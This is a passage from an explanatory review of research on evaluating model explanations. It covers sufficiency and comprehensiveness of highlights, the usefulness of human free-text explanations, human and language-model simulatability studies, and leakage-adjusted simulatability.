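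A fall in probability does not always mean a wrong answer, so Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. When RoBERTa received only the highlighted words, it became less accurate on e-SNLI but more accurate on MultiRC, where keeping only the highlights removed distracting text. They then trained RoBERTa on highlights alone, which improved its accuracy on highlights in four of the six datasets. Some of the poor sufficiency therefore came from testing the model on a kind of text it had not been trained on.

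In a further test, they deleted random words from the highlights and tracked sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose "moving" alone is enough for a classifier to recognise a good review. Deleting "well acted" from the highlight then leaves sufficiency high, but comprehensiveness falls because "well acted" is back in the text outside the highlight. This pattern, which indicates redundant reasons, was typical of the single-text tasks, especially film reviews. In MultiRC and e-SNLI, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, which suggests that the marked words work only in combination. A model that relies on one of several redundant reasons can therefore lose recall against a human highlight even if its reason is good.

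### Later findings on sufficiency

These results come from older models such as RoBERTa, which had roughly 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Current language models are much larger. *Towards Transparent AI* still describes the measures as widely adopted. But later work has made it less clear what sufficiency measures.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested four models of about the same size as RoBERTa, including the much newer ModernBERT, on six datasets. They expected models to learn most easily from human highlights that were sufficient by ERASER's definition, but found no reliable relation. For BERT, the correlation between a dataset's sufficiency value and the benefit of training on its highlights was −0.49, in the expected direction, but with only six datasets it was far from significant (p = 0.33).

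For single texts, the results often went the other way. Models tended to classify a text correctly when the words outside the highlight had contributed most to the output. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects how the highlight and its context interact, and propose calling it "contextual impact". But the pattern is probably partly a result of how they calculated sufficiency. They used the fall in the probability of the correct label, which can only be large if the full text made that probability high, and this usually means the model was right.

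They also found that highlights of hateful posts had better sufficiency when they included every word that any annotator marked than when they included only the words that all annotators marked. Some improvement is expected, because longer highlights leave out less of the text. The result still gives evaluators a reason to report how they merged annotations and to compare highlights of similar length.

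Together, the two studies undermine the idea that human highlights are a gold standard for faithfulness, but they don't provide a replacement. If a human highlight has low sufficiency, the annotator may have missed something, the model may rely on something else, or the shortened text may have confused the model. Comparing the highlight with a random one of the same length, or training a second model on highlights alone, helps separate these possibilities.

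### Whether free-text explanations help a model

Deleting a free-text explanation from the input is impossible, since it was never part of it. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, did the reverse and added human explanations to the input, to see whether they made models more accurate. They trained one model without explanations and another with them. They also gave explanations to the model trained without them when it answered test questions, a stage called inference. Their TREU score adds the two gains in accuracy (A):

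TREU = (A with explanations in training and at inference − A without any) + (A with explanations at inference only − A without any)

The table gives their results for T5, a Google language model. ECQA and the two versions of CoS-E contain multiple-choice common-sense questions. In ComVE, the model decides which of two sentences goes against common sense.

| Dataset | No explanations | At inference only | In training and at inference | TREU |
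|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.591 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.878 | 0.133 |
| e-SNLI | 0.907 | 0.676 | 0.981 | −0.157 |
| ComVE | 0.880 | 0.527 | 0.949 | −0.284 |

For ECQA, the two gains are 0.417 and 0.174, which sum to 0.591. The datasets rank in the same order with BART, the other model they tested. The gain at inference alone ranked e-SNLI and ComVE differently for the two models, which is one reason they give for adding the gain from training.

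The sum obscures a difference between training with explanations and adding them only at inference. Models trained with explanations did better on all five datasets, including the two with negative scores and the CoS-E sets that other researchers had criticised as noisy. Models given explanations only at inference often did much worse than without them. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation is the cause, because annotators often explain "neutral" by saying what a sentence does not imply, and accuracy on neutral pairs fell by more than 40%. They did not test this directly.

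Models trained with explanations seem to have learned mainly how to use the extra text. Yao and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 10% to 100% on ECQA and CoS-E v1.0, and found that more examples helped little after the first few. A model trained with explanations also did worse than the ordinary model when the explanations were missing. If it had learned the knowledge in them, it should have kept some of the benefit.

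An explanation can also help a model by giving the answer away. ECQA explains answers to the same source questions as CoS-E v1.11, but its explanations are about seven times as long and cover why each option is right or wrong. A model that reads them can reach 98.9% accuracy by picking the option described as correct. TREU does not separate giving the answer away from helping with the reasoning, so its ranking shows how much usable information about the correct answer each set of explanations contains. This is useful to know before training a model on the explanations, but it is not evidence that a model working without them uses the same reasons. Yao and colleagues also warn that people may not judge the higher-scoring explanations to be better.

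### When agreement is a fair target

There are at least three situations in which comparing a model's explanation with a human one is reasonable, each under its own conditions.

Sometimes the model is supposed to use reasons that people approve of. A website that removes abusive comments may want its classifier to act on insults and never on the writer's dialect. Human highlights of the insults then serve as a requirement, which a model fails if it relies on other words. By this standard, the token F1 of 0 in the Dahl example correctly indicates a fault in the classifier, once a separate test has confirmed that the classifier relies on her name.

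For this defence to work, the highlight must be faithful and the annotations must include every acceptable reason. Developers can try to guarantee faithfulness by design with the select-then-classify systems from the previous section. DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as inherently faithful, provided the two networks are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it. The selecting network processes the whole review, so it could settle on "positive" because of Dahl's name and then pass "moving" to the classifying network. The classifying network would use "moving", but the highlight would not show why the system as a whole reached its output.

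A second defence is that training on human highlights improves a model's explanations. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared two small neural networks that classify film reviews by giving each sentence a weight. One learned its weights from human highlights on 1,800 reviews, and the other learned attention weights from the labels alone. For 166 test reviews that both networks classified correctly, crowd workers saw the three highest-weighted sentences from each and chose the set that better supported the label. They preferred the highlight-trained network's sentences on 43.47% of the reviews and the attention network's on 20.48%, and called the two sets equal on the rest. When the attention network's sentences were compared with three random ones, workers preferred the network's on 57.23% of the reviews and the random ones on 15.66%.

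The workers' question was very close to what the annotators had done when they marked reasons for a label, so a network that imitates annotators had an advantage. The workers also could not judge which sentences had determined the output. The sentences they preferred are better explanations of the model only if they are also faithful to it, which Strout and colleagues didn't test. They noticed a possible drawback in the few reviews that both networks got wrong. The highlight-trained network tended to select sentences that supported the wrong label, while the attention network selected more that supported the right one. The attention network's explanations, though less persuasive, might therefore be more useful to someone checking the output.

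Training on human highlights does not reliably improve the classifier itself either. Kamp and colleagues penalised models during training when their attention departed from the highlights. This improved average performance in only 6 to 8 of 14 versions of the tasks, depending on the model. The best result was for BERT at detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics, where performance rose by a factor of 1.14, compared with 1.01 on familiar topics.

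Finally, an explanation may be evidence for a reader to check. A fact-checker given a claim and a highlighted sentence can decide whether the sentence refutes the claim, and it hardly matters how the model found the sentence. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate critically. In medicine, a language model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

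Treating an explanation as an argument requires a reader who has the time and knowledge to check the evidence, and a source to check it against. The explanation must also include evidence against the output, which annotators who marked only supporting words will not have provided. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is in tension with treating it as an argument. The two positions are compatible if the reader acts only on what they have verified. But if the reader uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the model on the next case, the explanation must be faithful.

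### Self-explanations and the tests for them

In an opinion paper without experiments, Herrewijnen and colleagues mainly discuss how researchers evaluate self-explanations. They make two criticisms of plausibility tests. First, the tests ignore expertise. A patient may find an explanation full of medical terms convincing, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is wrong or the facts are invented. Expertise also matters when people write reference explanations, since a crowd worker's explanation is a weak reference for a diagnosis. Second, using a single reference ignores legitimate variation among annotators, especially in subjective tasks such as hate speech detection.

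They also doubt that deletion tests like those above work for large language models. Jacovi and Goldberg had identified three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness, without endorsing them, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But one language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice.
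- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's output, so a change after a deletion may have little to do with the meaning of the deleted word.
- Parts of the input differ in importance and contribute independently. But a model may go on predicting a sentiment after every emotional word has gone, or refuse to answer because the text has become unnatural.

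These are good reasons to run each test several times and to compare the results with random deletions of the same length, but weaker reasons to give up deletion tests altogether. If a model's explanation is that "moving" determined its answer, but the answer stays the same without the word, the explanation may well be false, as Herrewijnen and colleagues concede. It could still be true if the review contains other good reasons for the same answer, so the evaluator should delete those too. Testing whether explanations help someone predict a model's answers to new inputs avoids damaged text but has other problems.

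Agreement with a human explanation is especially weak evidence about how a language model works. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can justify an answer much as people would, regardless of how it produced the answer.

### Checks before using annotations

An evaluator who still wants to use human explanations as the standard can work through these checks in order:

1. State whether the claim concerns the model, the evidence in the text, or the resemblance to human explanations. Only a claim about resemblance can rest on agreement alone.
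2. Read the annotation instructions. Check whether annotators marked every reason or just enough, whether they could mark evidence against the label, and whether they knew the subject as well as the intended users do.
3. Calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the human highlights on the model under study, with the correction for a blank input and random highlights for comparison. If the human highlights do poorly, don't treat closeness to them as a sign of faithfulness.
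4. Train a version of the model with a known shortcut, such as a director's name. If the explanation method that reveals the shortcut scores lower than one that hides it, the agreement score can't be used to choose a method for finding faults.
5. Score a rival that had no access to the model, such as explanations from an unrelated language model.
6. Report right and wrong outputs separately, because the annotations justify only the correct label.

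The fifth check adapts an argument about language models that explain people's decisions, from *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026). Wang points out that a persuasive narrator could pass many of the usual tests without having identified the cause of a decision, and asks researchers to show that their evidence rules out this possibility. Gemini was such a narrator in the study of diagnosis codes from the previous section.

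What an evaluator may claim from the score depends on whether a separate test has supported the explanation's faithfulness:

| | Separate evidence of faithfulness | No such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | On these examples, the model probably relies on reasons that the annotators accept | The explanation resembles what annotators gave; the model's actual reasons remain unknown |
| Low agreement | The model probably relies on other reasons, which may be faults or valid reasons that the annotators left out | The explanation, the model or the annotations could be responsible, and someone has to inspect the examples |

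## Testing whether people can predict what the model will do

An explanation that resembles a human one may still teach people nothing about the model. A more direct test is to let people study explanations and then ask them to predict what the model will do with a new input. If their predictions improve, they have probably learned something about its behaviour. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well someone can predict a model's outputs, and they usually compare it with and without the model's explanations.

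### The basic experiment

Take the earlier classifier that relies on the word "cinema", and suppose it calls every review with that word positive and every other review negative. An experiment on its explanations could run like this:

1. Participants study 16 reviews together with the classifier's outputs.
2. They predict its outputs for 32 new reviews.
3. They study the 16 reviews again, now with explanations.
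4. They predict the outputs for the same 32 reviews again.

The main result is the gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If participants get 20 of the 32 right in step 2 and 24 right in step 4, their accuracy rises from 62.5% to 75%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points.

This design is called forward prediction. In counterfactual prediction, participants instead start from a single input and the model's output for it, such as "A dreary evening at the cinema" and "positive", and see an edited version of the input, "A dreary evening at the theatre". They predict the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation and later with an explanation of the original output. An explanation that highlights "cinema" would help them, because the edit removed that word. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal, participants had to think of the change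 themselves, which is harder to run with many people.

Forward prediction requires people to find a pattern across several examples and remember it, while counterfactual prediction only requires them to work out what mattered for the output in front of them. An explanation can therefore help people with one task but not the other.

Researchers can also compare two groups instead of testing the same people twice. Testing the same people twice controls for differences between individuals, but participants may improve because they have seen the reviews before. A group that completes both rounds without explanations would show how much of the improvement comes from practice.

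### Preventing false gains

Some explanations reveal the answer. LIME's display, for example, can include an estimate of the classifier's output, and a sentence such as "the reviewer loved the film" makes "positive" easy to guess. Participants who see these explanations next to the test cases can score well without understanding the model. Researchers therefore hide explanations during a forward test, and in a counterfactual test they explain only the original input. When they can't hide the explanation, they can adjust the score for this leakage.

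Participants can also score well by ignoring the classifier and working out the correct label. If a classifier is right 81% of the time, someone who always gives the correct label will predict 81% of its outputs. Testing participants on equal numbers of examples that the classifier gets right and wrong lowers this strategy's score to 50%.

The instructions also need to ask for the model's answer, not the participant's own. A participant who answers "negative" for "A dreary evening at the cinema" has judged the review correctly but failed to predict the classifier's answer. Finally, participants should make a prediction for every case. If they can skip cases, an explanation that applies to only a few inputs will look better than it is.

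### Five explanation methods compared

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined all these controls in one study. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions. Some participants predicted whether a neural network would classify a one-sentence film review as positive or negative. Others predicted whether a network would classify a person's income as above $50,000 from tabular census data. Both networks were right a little over 80% of the time.

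The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gives weights to the words or variables that mattered most.
- Anchor finds a rule that nearly guarantees the output, such as "the review contains 'bittersweet'".
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends in a different output.
- Prototype shows the most similar case from a learned set, and marks important words if there are any.
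- Composite combines the other four.

The table gives the gains in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The left two columns group the predictions by type of data, and the right two group the same predictions by type of test.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
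| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tabular data and Prototype on counterfactual prediction. Both results are uncertain, because about one in 20 intervals at this confidence level would exclude zero by chance if no method worked. Prototype is also a classifier itself, so people in that group were predicting the outputs of a different model from the other groups. No method clearly helped on text, but the intervals are so wide that most methods could still have produced a gain of ten points.

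Hase and Bansal overstate what their study shows when they argue that its design lets them attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. Participants also studied the examples a second time and had already seen the test cases, and no group repeated the test without explanations.

In one of their counterfactual items, the network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a negative weight to "sucks", so participants could infer that the output would stay the same. With LIME or Prototype, participants got five of six predictions right, up from three of six.

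The other item began with "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the network also classified as positive. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed other words, and the output became negative. Anchor's explanation was that reviews with "bittersweet" come out positive. That is a sufficient condition for the output, but participants needed a necessary one, because a sufficient condition gives no information about a review without the word. LIME gave only tiny weights to the changed words. Participants got 7 of 13 predictions right, and no method improved on the first round.

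Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations averaged 5.10 on tabular data, second only to LIME at 5.36, although their gain in accuracy there was almost zero. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal checked whether people who rated an explanation higher also predicted the output better. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points for text, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for tabular data. They found no evidence that ratings identify helpful explanations, though these intervals don't rule out a modest relationship.

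### Editing the input to change the output

Some participants in that study found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time of the forward test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore gave participants one test case after every two training cases. It also let them edit the text and see how the model responded.

Participants predicted whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake. People are poor at spotting fake reviews, so they have few expectations of their own to confuse with the classifier's behaviour. After each prediction, participants had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident or changed its output. The edits had to preserve the guest's opinion of the hotel, so participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not add a complaint about rude staff. During training,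 participants saw an explanation after making their prediction, and it updated as they typed. In the test, they could still see how the classifier responded to their edits, but they saw no explanation.

The 173 participants each worked through 20 training and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. Separate groups saw different explanations, and a control group saw none. For BERT, Arora and colleagues tested LIME, Integrated Gradients, and word weights from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT. Another group saw the linear model's weights and a list of the 20 strongest words for each label.

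| Explanation for BERT | Correct predictions | Outputs changed in training | Outputs changed in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Weights from the linear model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly improved people's predictions, but the word list helped them edit reviews to change BERT's output. After allowing for differences between sets of test reviews, Arora and colleagues estimate that people who had studied the weights and the list changed the output 18.7 percentage points more often than the control group (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6). About one in five of their edits used a word from the list. Integrated Gradients helped with editing only while people could see it.

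The editing task can detect partial knowledge that a prediction test misses. A participant may know that certain words make BERT more likely to output "fake" without knowing how BERT weighs them against the rest of the review. Knowing this is enough to lower BERT's confidence by editing the review, but often not enough to predict its output. Editing is also much closer to what someone trying to fool a classifier would do.

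A second experiment, with a linear classifier, gave weaker results. The classifier's own word weights made editing much more effective during training, but in the test they increased the average reduction in confidence by only 2.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this significant at the 5% level in the text, although the interval in their table, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

Both this study and the one by Hase and Bansal tested small classifiers that predate current language models. Their designs are still useful, but we can't infer from their results how well people would predict what a current model will do.

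### When the model explains itself

A language model's explanation can be a general claim that people can apply to new questions. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that "all birds can fly", people will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models meet such expectations.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. This sensible explanation would lead a reader to expect a "yes" when GPT-4 was asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

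The experiment had four stages. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Language models then wrote follow-up questions that the explanation should help with, ten for each explanation in the main dataset. People judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up, and the researchers discarded those for which it did not. Finally, the model answered the remaining questions. Chen and colleagues calculated two scores:

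precision = follow-ups where the model gave the implied answer / all follow-ups with an implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these follow-ups

Suppose people can infer an answer from the explanation for six of the ten follow-up questions, and the model gives that answer for five of those six. Precision is 5/6, or 0.83. If the six questions have an average similarity of 0.3, generality is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. An explanation about all birds should have higher generality than one about eagles' wings, because it applies to more varied questions. It isn't necessarily more precise, and the researchers found almost no correlation between the two scores.

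Chen and colleagues used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether a monkey would outlive a human. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer did not score clearly higher than a justification written after it. As a check, they made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score can at least detect explanations that are obviously wrong for the model.

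Precision was also almost unrelated to plausibility. For each question, the researchers compared four explanations: reasoning text and a later justification from each of the two models. The average rank correlation between precision and plausibility was 0.021, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.376. But each precision score comes from only a few questions, so the scores are noisy, which would weaken any correlation.

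The experiment had no condition without explanations, so we can't tell from the 84% precision whether the explanations improved people's predictions. Someone who knew only that the model had said eagles can fly might still guess its answer about sparrows. The instructions also told people to judge what followed logically from the explanation, so precision measures whether the model's answers are consistent with its explanation. People might have predicted different answers on their own.

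### More confidence, little more accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Twenty-eight student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The instructions told them to guess the "robot's" answer even if they thought it was wrong.

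The researchers used seven sets of follow-ups. Three language models each wrote one set. Each of the other four sets consists of the original questions changed in a specific way, for example by adding background facts or replacing "all" with "some". The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
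| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Changes an assumption ("If sea level were 4,000 metres higher…") | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Adds background facts | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Replaces a key term | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Changes a quantity word | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| **Overall** | **0.614** | **0.634** | **0.020** |

With 100 questions of each kind, the overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth give no confidence interval for it, and a difference this small could easily be chance. Although their predictions hardly improved, participants became much more confident in them, with confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of that rise may come from doing the task a second time.

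Hong and Roth write in the abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models. The table doesn't support this for people, whose accuracy fell slightly on one set of questions and didn't change on another. Their description in the body of the paper, "modest and uneven", is more accurate.

The participants' comments suggest why the effect was uneven. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. One participant read that certain programmes provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred that GPT-4 would answer that few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations distracted participants. After reading that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant abandoned a correct prediction and expected the model to answer that police work is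 dangerous. When the follow-up barely differed from the original question, people usually expected the same answer and were often right without an explanation.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, and by about 0.15 for GPT-4.1, the stronger one. These gains are many times larger than the human gain, but people had to choose "yes" or "no", while the language models could also reply that they were unable to guess, which counted as wrong.

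This difference in scoring accounts for much of the language models' gain. When GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, reasoning text raised its overall accuracy from 0.476 to 0.807. The share of questions it attempted also rose, from 57% to 91%, but its accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 0.843 to 0.882. If it had guessed the rest with 50% accuracy, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.85, about half the actual gain.

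A language model and the human participants made the same prediction on about 60% of the questions that both had seen (0.601 without explanations and 0.591 with them). That is not much higher than the 50% agreement expected by chance on yes/no questions. The language models' gains are therefore poor evidence of how much people would benefit.

### Can people follow reasoning text?

The reasoning text in these experiments was short, but newer reasoning models can write many sentences before an answer. Readers may take these sentences as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences influenced later ones.

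The researchers collected reasoning texts by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school-level maths problems. To test whether a target sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else before the target, and had the model write the next sentence again. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random variation could not explain a difference. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a scale up to 10. A rating of 2 or less counted as a dependence and 8 or more as no dependence, and they excluded pairs in between. They could not test the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would have written the deleted sentence again.

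Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they read the reasoning up to a target sentence and had to pick which one of four earlier sentences would change the target if deleted. As a hint, they also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody got more than 48% right. Education, a technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. Participants did much better on DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%, below chance).

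On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same option. Levy and colleagues give the accuracy of these majority answers as 42% in the abstract, but as 40% in the introduction and results. The correct figure must be 40% (10 of 25), since no whole number of correct answers out of 25 gives 42%. So agreement among readers was not a reliable sign that they had understood the text.

### Is deletion the right test of dependence?

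Deleting a sentence intervenes on the model, so it gives better evidence than asking whether two sentences seem related. It can also reveal influences that readers would not suspect. In one text, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the price of 16 glasses and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this check depended on an earlier calculation. But when the researchers deleted the opening words, "Okay, let's see," the model skipped the check and moved to its conclusion.

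But deletion misses information that appears more than once. One problem gives the number of sheep in Seattle and says that Charleston has four times as many. The target sentence multiplies 20 by 4. People most often chose a sentence repeating that Charleston has four times as many sheep. Deleting it made no difference, probably because the same fact appears in the problem and again just before the target. The test counted this choice as wrong, although the model may well have used the information. Redundant words in a film review cause the same difficulty for deletion tests of highlights.

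Deleting a sentence can also change when a model writes something without changing how it solves the problem. In a question about an interrupted download, the researchers deleted "First, let me break down the problem into parts." Qwen-3 then wrote almost the same thing at the target position: "Let me break it down step by step." The original target, a question about whether the download had lost its progress, might have come a sentence or two later. The test compares only the next sentence, so it counted the difference as a dependence.

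The instructions asked which deletion would change the target, so participants were scored on the question they had been given. But predicting the next sentence is different from identifying the facts that an answer depends on. The study is good evidence that people cannot predict the effects of small deletions by reading the text, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand its argument, because nobody tested whether the deletions changed the final answer.

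A stronger test would delete every statement of a fact at once, or change the fact everywhere it appears, for example from 20 sheep to 30. Researchers could then compare the next several sentences and the final answer with the originals. If readers still chose the wrong sentences, redundancy or a change in order would be a much less plausible explanation.

### What a gain shows

A gain that practice can't explain shows that an explanation gave people usable information about the model's outputs on the cases tested, but not that it describes how the model produced them. For example, the word list that helped people change BERT's outputs came from a much simpler model. It helped because the two models responded to many of the same words, though they compute their outputs in very different ways.

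The size of a gain also depends on the test cases. Take the classifier that relies on "cinema", and suppose that people without explanations predict its output from the tone of a review. After seeing "cinema" highlighted in several examples, they predict from that word instead and are always right. In a test of 20 reviews, the result depends entirely on how many have a tone that conflicts with the "cinema" rule:

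| Reviews where tone and rule conflict | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 2 of 20 | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |

The explanation and what people learned from it are the same in every row. If the tone always matches the correct label, the conflicting reviews are exactly the ones the classifier gets wrong. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs then shows a gain of 50 points, even if only one review in ten is a conflict in everyday use. The balanced test is better for checking whether people have found the fault, while a realistic mix better estimates how much the explanation would help in practice. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend that users and developers decide which follow-up questions matter to them.

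A study that selects test cases because the explanation implies an answer to them will overstate how much the explanation helps, since people in real use also meet cases it doesn't cover. Cases that nearly repeat the original input can hide a gain, because people already predict them well without the explanation. Participants' prior knowledge can also hide a gain, since someone who has used a model for months may have little left to learn from its explanations.

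A gain of zero may mean that the explanation contained nothing useful, that participants forgot it, that the cases were too easy, or that the study had too few people to detect an effect. A negative gain is more informative, because it suggests that the explanation misled people. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used language models as predictors and found that training a model to explain itself produced confident, specific explanations that helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which also used language models as predictors, found larger normalised gains from explanations written for users than from the much longer reasoning text.

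Evaluators should report accuracy with and without explanations for each kind of test case, alongside the overall gain. They should also record participants' confidence, since an explanation that makes people surer but no more accurate may leave them worse off.

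## Using language models in place of human participants

In many recent prediction tests, a language model replaces the human participants. It learns from the explanations and then predicts what another model will do. The main reason is that human predictions are expensive to collect. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, needed 1,800 of them to check an automated score on 600 examples, less than 1% of their data. A model can also learn from thousands of examples, while people in the studies described so far saw a few dozen. It can predict the same case with and without an explanation and keep no memory of the first attempt, which removes practice effects. Other researchers can rerun the test with the same model and prompts.

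A language model used in place of human participants has to benefit from the same explanations they do, though it doesn't have to predict as accurately. If people learn more from one kind of explanation than from another, the model should too. Hong and Roth found that the same self-explanations helped language models far more than they helped students, which is one reason to doubt that models generally meet this requirement.

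### Explanations that give the answer away

One example from Hase and colleagues is a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who reads that sentence can pick the output without reading the question.

Hase and colleagues trained T5, the Google language model from the earlier study of human explanations, to act as the participant, or simulator. T5 predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. This doesn't make it a bad explanation, since a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. By T5's estimate, human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in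 e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues therefore keep the leaking explanations but calculate their gain separately. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the average of the two gains:

LAS = (gain on leaking examples + gain on non-leaking examples) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak:

| Examples | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 60 (75%) | 80 (100%) | 25 points |
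| 20 not leaking | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
| All 100 | 72 (72%) | 90 (90%) | 18 points |

The ordinary gain is 18 points, but LAS is (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5. The correction can be much larger in practice. For one system trained on e-SNLI, T5 predicted 93.7% of outputs correctly when it saw the explanations, yet LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead T5. Human explanations had LAS scores of 14.7 on CoS-E and 4.3 on e-SNLI.

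Equal weighting is a drawback when nearly every explanation leaks. If 97% do, the other 3% determine half of the score, and those examples may well be unusual.

To check T5 against people, three of the researchers acted as simulators. They agreed with T5 fairly well about which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53) but less about which ones helped (0.29). In 159 of the 600 examples, the explanation turned a wrong prediction by T5 into a right one. It did the same for the researchers in only 50 of these and made no difference to them in another 104, often because they could already predict the output from the input. Unlike T5, the researchers had not trained on the model's outputs, and they were experts, so this check is weak evidence about ordinary users.

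### Explanations that only the student sees

Another way to prevent leakage is to remove the explanations before the test. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained "student" models to imitate a "teacher", a BERT classifier of film reviews. Some students learned from the reviews and the teacher's outputs alone. Others also received highlights of the 10% of words that an explanation method scored highest. One version of the training penalized these students when their attention departed from the highlighted words, and another trained them to reproduce the highlights as well as the outputs. All students then predicted the teacher's outputs for new reviews without highlights.

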